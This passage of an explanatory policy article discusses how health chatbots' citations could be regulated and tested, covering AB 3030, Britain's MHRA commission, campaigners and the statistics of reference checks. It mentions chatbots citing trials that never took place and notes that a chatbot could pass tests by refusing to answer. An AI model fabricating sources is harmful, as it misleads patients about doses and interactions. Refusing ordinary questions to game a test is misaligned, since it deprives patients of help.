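Some American states require healthcare providers to disclose that they use AI. California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies to health facilities, clinics and doctors' practices that use generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information. Each message must include instructions for contacting a human and a disclaimer that AI generated it. In an online chat, the disclaimer must stay on screen throughout. The provider can leave the disclaimer out if a licensed professional reads and reviews the message first. Texas has also required providers to disclose their use of AI in treatment since January 2026.

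These laws would do little about the ibuprofen footnotes. AB 3030 covers a clinic's chatbot but not one that a patient downloads from a technology company. Even a clinic's chatbot could include the required disclaimer and still cite a trial that never took place. The law's requirement to include instructions for reaching a human is more useful, since it gives the patient somebody to ask.

### What Britain's National Commission recommends

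The MHRA set up an independent commission in September 2025 to advise on regulating AI in healthcare. The commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people and published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. According to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the commission wants new AI devices to start under close supervision and regulators to monitor them throughout their working life. It also wants the public to be able to search for safety information about each device, including adverse incidents, and the MHRA to have stronger enforcement powers.

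Neither that summary nor HTN's longer account contains a recommendation specifically for consumer chatbots. The proposals that could affect them most are about definitions, such as one HTN describes to update the definition of a medical device to clarify when software counts as one. The commission also found that makers themselves declare many AI products to be Class I, and that some may need more oversight before release.

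Other proposals fit consumer chatbots poorly. The L-plate scheme relies on partnerships with healthcare providers that can show they are ready for AI, and the commission wants contracts to divide responsibility between the maker and the provider. When someone asks a chatbot about ibuprofen at home, no provider is involved, so nobody has the provider's duties unless a new rule assigns them to the maker.

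Ministers accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October. The regulator will consult from 2027 on how to decide which AI products are devices and which class they belong in (MHRA, *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission*, 2026). A full timetable is due by spring 2027. Separate reforms to the rules that devices must meet before sale were already in draft by June 2026, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve. The consultation is probably Britain's best opportunity to bring consumer chatbots within the rules.

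Industry will press for a narrow definition. techUK, the trade association for British technology companies, has asked the MHRA to avoid capturing general AI by accident and complains that the boundaries are blurred. The concern is reasonable, because a definition that covered every program that can display information about a drug would include search engines and word processors. Regulators could avoid classifying whole products by applying the duty to particular kinds of statement, such as those about doses and interactions.

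### Campaigners, a hazard list and a German court

PIF, the organisation behind the PIF TICK quality mark, wants a UK-wide framework for safe AI-generated health information that directs people to trusted, evidence-based sources. It is campaigning with four large charities, including Macmillan Cancer Support and Cancer Research UK, and has gathered signatures for an open letter to the government. PIF reports that almost half of its members have seen inaccuracies or misinformation about their subject in Google's AI Overviews. The Eve Appeal tested ChatGPT by posing as patients with symptoms of the five gynaecological cancers, and found that the chatbot missed symptoms and gave some outdated or inappropriate advice.

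PIF and its members have interests of their own, although these don't make the complaints wrong. More than six in ten health charities have seen fewer visits to their websites since AI summaries appeared, and a rule that favoured approved sources would send some readers back. Such a rule might also make PIF's mark more valuable.

ECRI, an American patient safety organisation, put the misuse of AI chatbots first on its list of health technology hazards for 2026. EMARKETER's *Watchdog raises concerns over consumer use of health AI chatbots* notes that the list usually features device misuse and cybersecurity, and that ECRI had previously included AI in clinical work. The ranking is an expert judgement about where attention is needed, not a measure of how many people chatbots have hurt. It covers every kind of bad answer, whether or not the answer cites a source.

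PIF reports that a German court has found Google liable for false statements in its AI Overviews and treated them as Google's own words. If other courts agreed, suppliers could not defend a false summary by pointing to the page it cited, so they would have a strong reason to check that the cited pages support their summaries. However, the ruling doesn't bind courts in Britain or the United States, and liability for false statements may not cover a true statement with an invented reference.

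### Rules that a tester could apply

These rules are specific enough to test. A regulator could not enforce an instruction to "use trustworthy sources", because two honest testers could disagree about whether a chatbot had followed it. The limits in them are illustrative, and a regulator would need to set its own.

| Property | Rule | Test | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Every reference shown leads to the work itself or its record at the publisher | Software looks up each reference, and a person checks those it can't find | No failures in 3,000 |
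| Description | The title, publisher and link belong to the same work | Software compares each detail with the record | No wrong links in 3,000; fewer than 1% with smaller errors |
| Support | Every statement about a dose, interaction, warning or need for care has full support | Two clinicians compare the statement with the source, and a third settles disagreements | No dangerous mismatches in 3,000; fewer than 2% of any other kind |
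| Approval | Every source is on a published, dated list, and nobody has withdrawn it | Software checks the list and the retraction records | No withdrawn sources in 3,000 |
| Flags | The answer names any missing fact that would change the advice | Testers ask questions with one important fact left out | No missed flags in 300 dangerous cases |

The limit for support treats dangerous mismatches separately because trained reviewers often disagree about partial support. If two clinicians differ on one claim-source pair in five, a limit of one failure in 1,000 across all mismatches would mostly measure their disagreements. They are much more likely to agree that an NHS page does not support the claim that ibuprofen is safe with ramipril.

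A chatbot could pass all five tests by refusing to answer, so testers also need to record how many questions it declines and whether it still gives emergency instructions when it has no source. In a fair test, the supplier would not see the questions beforehand. The questions would include spelling mistakes, missing details and subjects outside the approved list, as patients' questions do.

### How much a clean test proves

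Suppose testers check 3,000 references and find no failures. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of such a clean result would be

$$(1-0.001)^{3000}\approx 0.05$$

So the testers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. The rule of three gives the same answer. It approximates the upper limit as $3/n$ after $n$ independent checks with no failures.

A small test cannot rule out a low rate of invented references. Grok 4 invented none of its roughly 180 references on surgery, but by the rule of three, its true rate could still be as high as 1.7% at 95% confidence.

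Even the larger test allows for many failures at scale. A service that gave 50 million answers a day, each with one reference, could still produce up to

$$50{,}000{,}000\times 0.001=50{,}000$$

bad references a day. That is an upper limit and not an estimate, and the true number could be zero. Most of the failures would also be harmless. But with five references in each answer, the limit rises to 250,000 a day.

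With one reference per answer, lowering the limit to 50 a day would take about three million checks with no failures. Software could check that this many references exist, but checking that they support the answers would take one clinician 250,000 hours at five minutes each. Human testing can catch a poor product before release, but it can't prove that a very large service almost never fails.

Requiring zero failures can also reject good products. If the acceptable limit is 1 failure in 1,000 checks, a chatbot with a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000 fails half as often as allowed, yet it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 checks without a failure. A chatbot with a rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 74% chance. Testers can make the test fairer by running more checks and allowing a few failures.

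| Failures allowed | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | About 3,000 |
| 1 | About 4,750 |
| 2 | About 6,300 |
| 5 | About 10,500 |

The supplier has to set the number of checks before the test starts. If it could keep adding checks until the results looked good, or repeat a failed test until it passed, the 95% figure would no longer hold.

The word "independent" matters just as much, because bad references cluster. Suppose the 3,000 references come from 300 answers with ten references each, and the correlation between references in the same answer is 0.3. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample by a factor called the design effect:

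$$\frac{3000}{1+(10-1)\times 0.3}=\frac{3000}{3.7}\approx 811$$

The test is then equivalent to only about 811 independent checks, and a clean result puts the rate below roughly 1 in 270. Taking one reference from each of 3,000 answers avoids this problem.

The checkers' mistakes also weaken the proof. If they miss one failure in five, a test of 3,000 in which they find no failures shows only that the true failure rate is below about 1 in 800.

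### Checking after release

A test before release covers only one version of the model, search software and source list, and suppliers change all three often. The commission's call for continuous monitoring suits chatbots well in this respect. A supplier could rerun the full test after major changes and check a random sample of live answers every day.

Suppose a chatbot normally fails once in 1,000 answers, and an update raises the rate to one in 100. A supplier that checks 300 answers a day could raise the alarm at the first failure or wait for several on the same day.

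| Alarm rule | Days with an alarm at the normal rate | Chance of an alarm on the first bad day |
|---|---|---|
| One or more failures | 26% | 95% |
| Three or more failures | 0.4% | 58% |

The first rule catches the fault almost at once, but it also gives a false alarm about every four days, and staff would soon ignore it. The second gives a false alarm less than twice a year and has a 92% chance of catching the fault within three days. For a fault as serious as a wrong dose, one confirmed case should be enough to start an investigation.

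Random samples will miss rare dangers, because few of the 300 answers will be about drug interactions. Suppliers can check more answers on dangerous subjects, rerun a fixed set of questions such as the one about ibuprofen and ramipril, and give patients and pharmacists an easy way to report a bad answer. Britain has the Yellow Card scheme for reporting problems with medicines and devices, and HTN reports that the commission wants to improve it. A report about a chatbot would be useful only if it included the answer and its footnotes, so the supplier would need to keep both, along with the version of each source the chatbot used.
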